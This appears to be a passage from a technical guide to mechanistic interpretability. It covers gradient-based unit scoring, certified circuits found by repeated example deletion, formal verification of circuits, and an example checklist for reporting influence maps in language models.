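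A unit's score is the directional agreement of its block's gradients across examples, multiplied by the unit's share of the block's main directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, rankings by this score did about as well as EAP and its variants, or better. On the name sentences in GPT-2 small, the highest-ranked heads in the top ten all belonged to the known circuit.

This method scores attention heads and whole MLP weight matrices by how the loss depends on their weights. It can't replace an influence map, which measures how one activation affects another, but a researcher could easily borrow its averaging over paraphrases. If a link between two neurons disappears when the researcher rewords the prompts, it probably depends on the wording and not on the task.

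### Certified circuits

A bootstrap shows how much a circuit varied in the samples tried. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead give a guarantee that covers every small change to the set of examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example with probability p, and run the search on the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this many times, and count how often the search selects each component.
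3. Include the component if its selection rate is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the rate is below 1 − τ. Otherwise, make no decision about it.

With high confidence, the decisions to include or exclude components stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ at 0.95, r is 5 when p is 0.9 but 0 when p is 0.5, which gives no useful guarantee. To get one, the search therefore has to give consistent results from a small fraction of the examples. With 100 examples and p at 0.9, each search would use only about ten.

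Anani and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, where they used EAP-IG for the name sentences and the later-year task. The certified language circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. For image classifiers, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images improved by up to 56%.

The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified result can still be wrong. If attribution patching misses a link on every prompt because the target is saturated, the method will certify with high confidence that the link should be left out. A researcher could certify an influence map in the same way by treating each link as a component and counting how often its average effect exceeds a fixed size. This also takes no further runs if the effects for each prompt are already stored.

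*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses tools for proving properties of neural networks to find circuits that are guaranteed to remain valid over a continuous range of inputs, or of values patched into the units outside the circuit. The guarantee over patched values addresses a weakness of ordinary patching, which tests only the values the researcher chose. In the paper's experiments, this method gave much stronger guarantees than testing a sample of inputs.

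### What to report

Many disagreements between maps come from choices that a reader can't reconstruct from a diagram of neurons and arrows. A report should state at least eight things. The entries on the right describe an imaginary map made with the workflow above:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Units | MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token; activations taken after the gate |
| Prompts | 100 pairs of factual prompts to choose the links and 100 new pairs to test them; each pair differs only in the subject |
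| Perturbation and size | Activation copied from the contrasting prompt into the original; median change of 1.2 standard deviations |
| Target | Both inputs of 100 neurons in the last eight layers, in standard deviations |
| What was frozen | Nothing for total effects; all heads, neurons and normalization scales in between for direct effects |
| Control | 20 random vectors for each layer and size |
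| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling the prompts; cancellation ratio for each link; bound on missed effects |
| Links verified | All links shown were measured forward, and 83% kept their sign and exceeded the controls on new prompts |

The last item needs two numbers, because a researcher can verify every link in a diagram after measuring only a small fraction of the possible links. In this workflow, steps 3 and 4 measure at most 6,984 sources against 100 targets, or about 700,000 links. That is roughly 1.6% of the 44 million possible links to those targets, and the rest of the map is gradient estimates.
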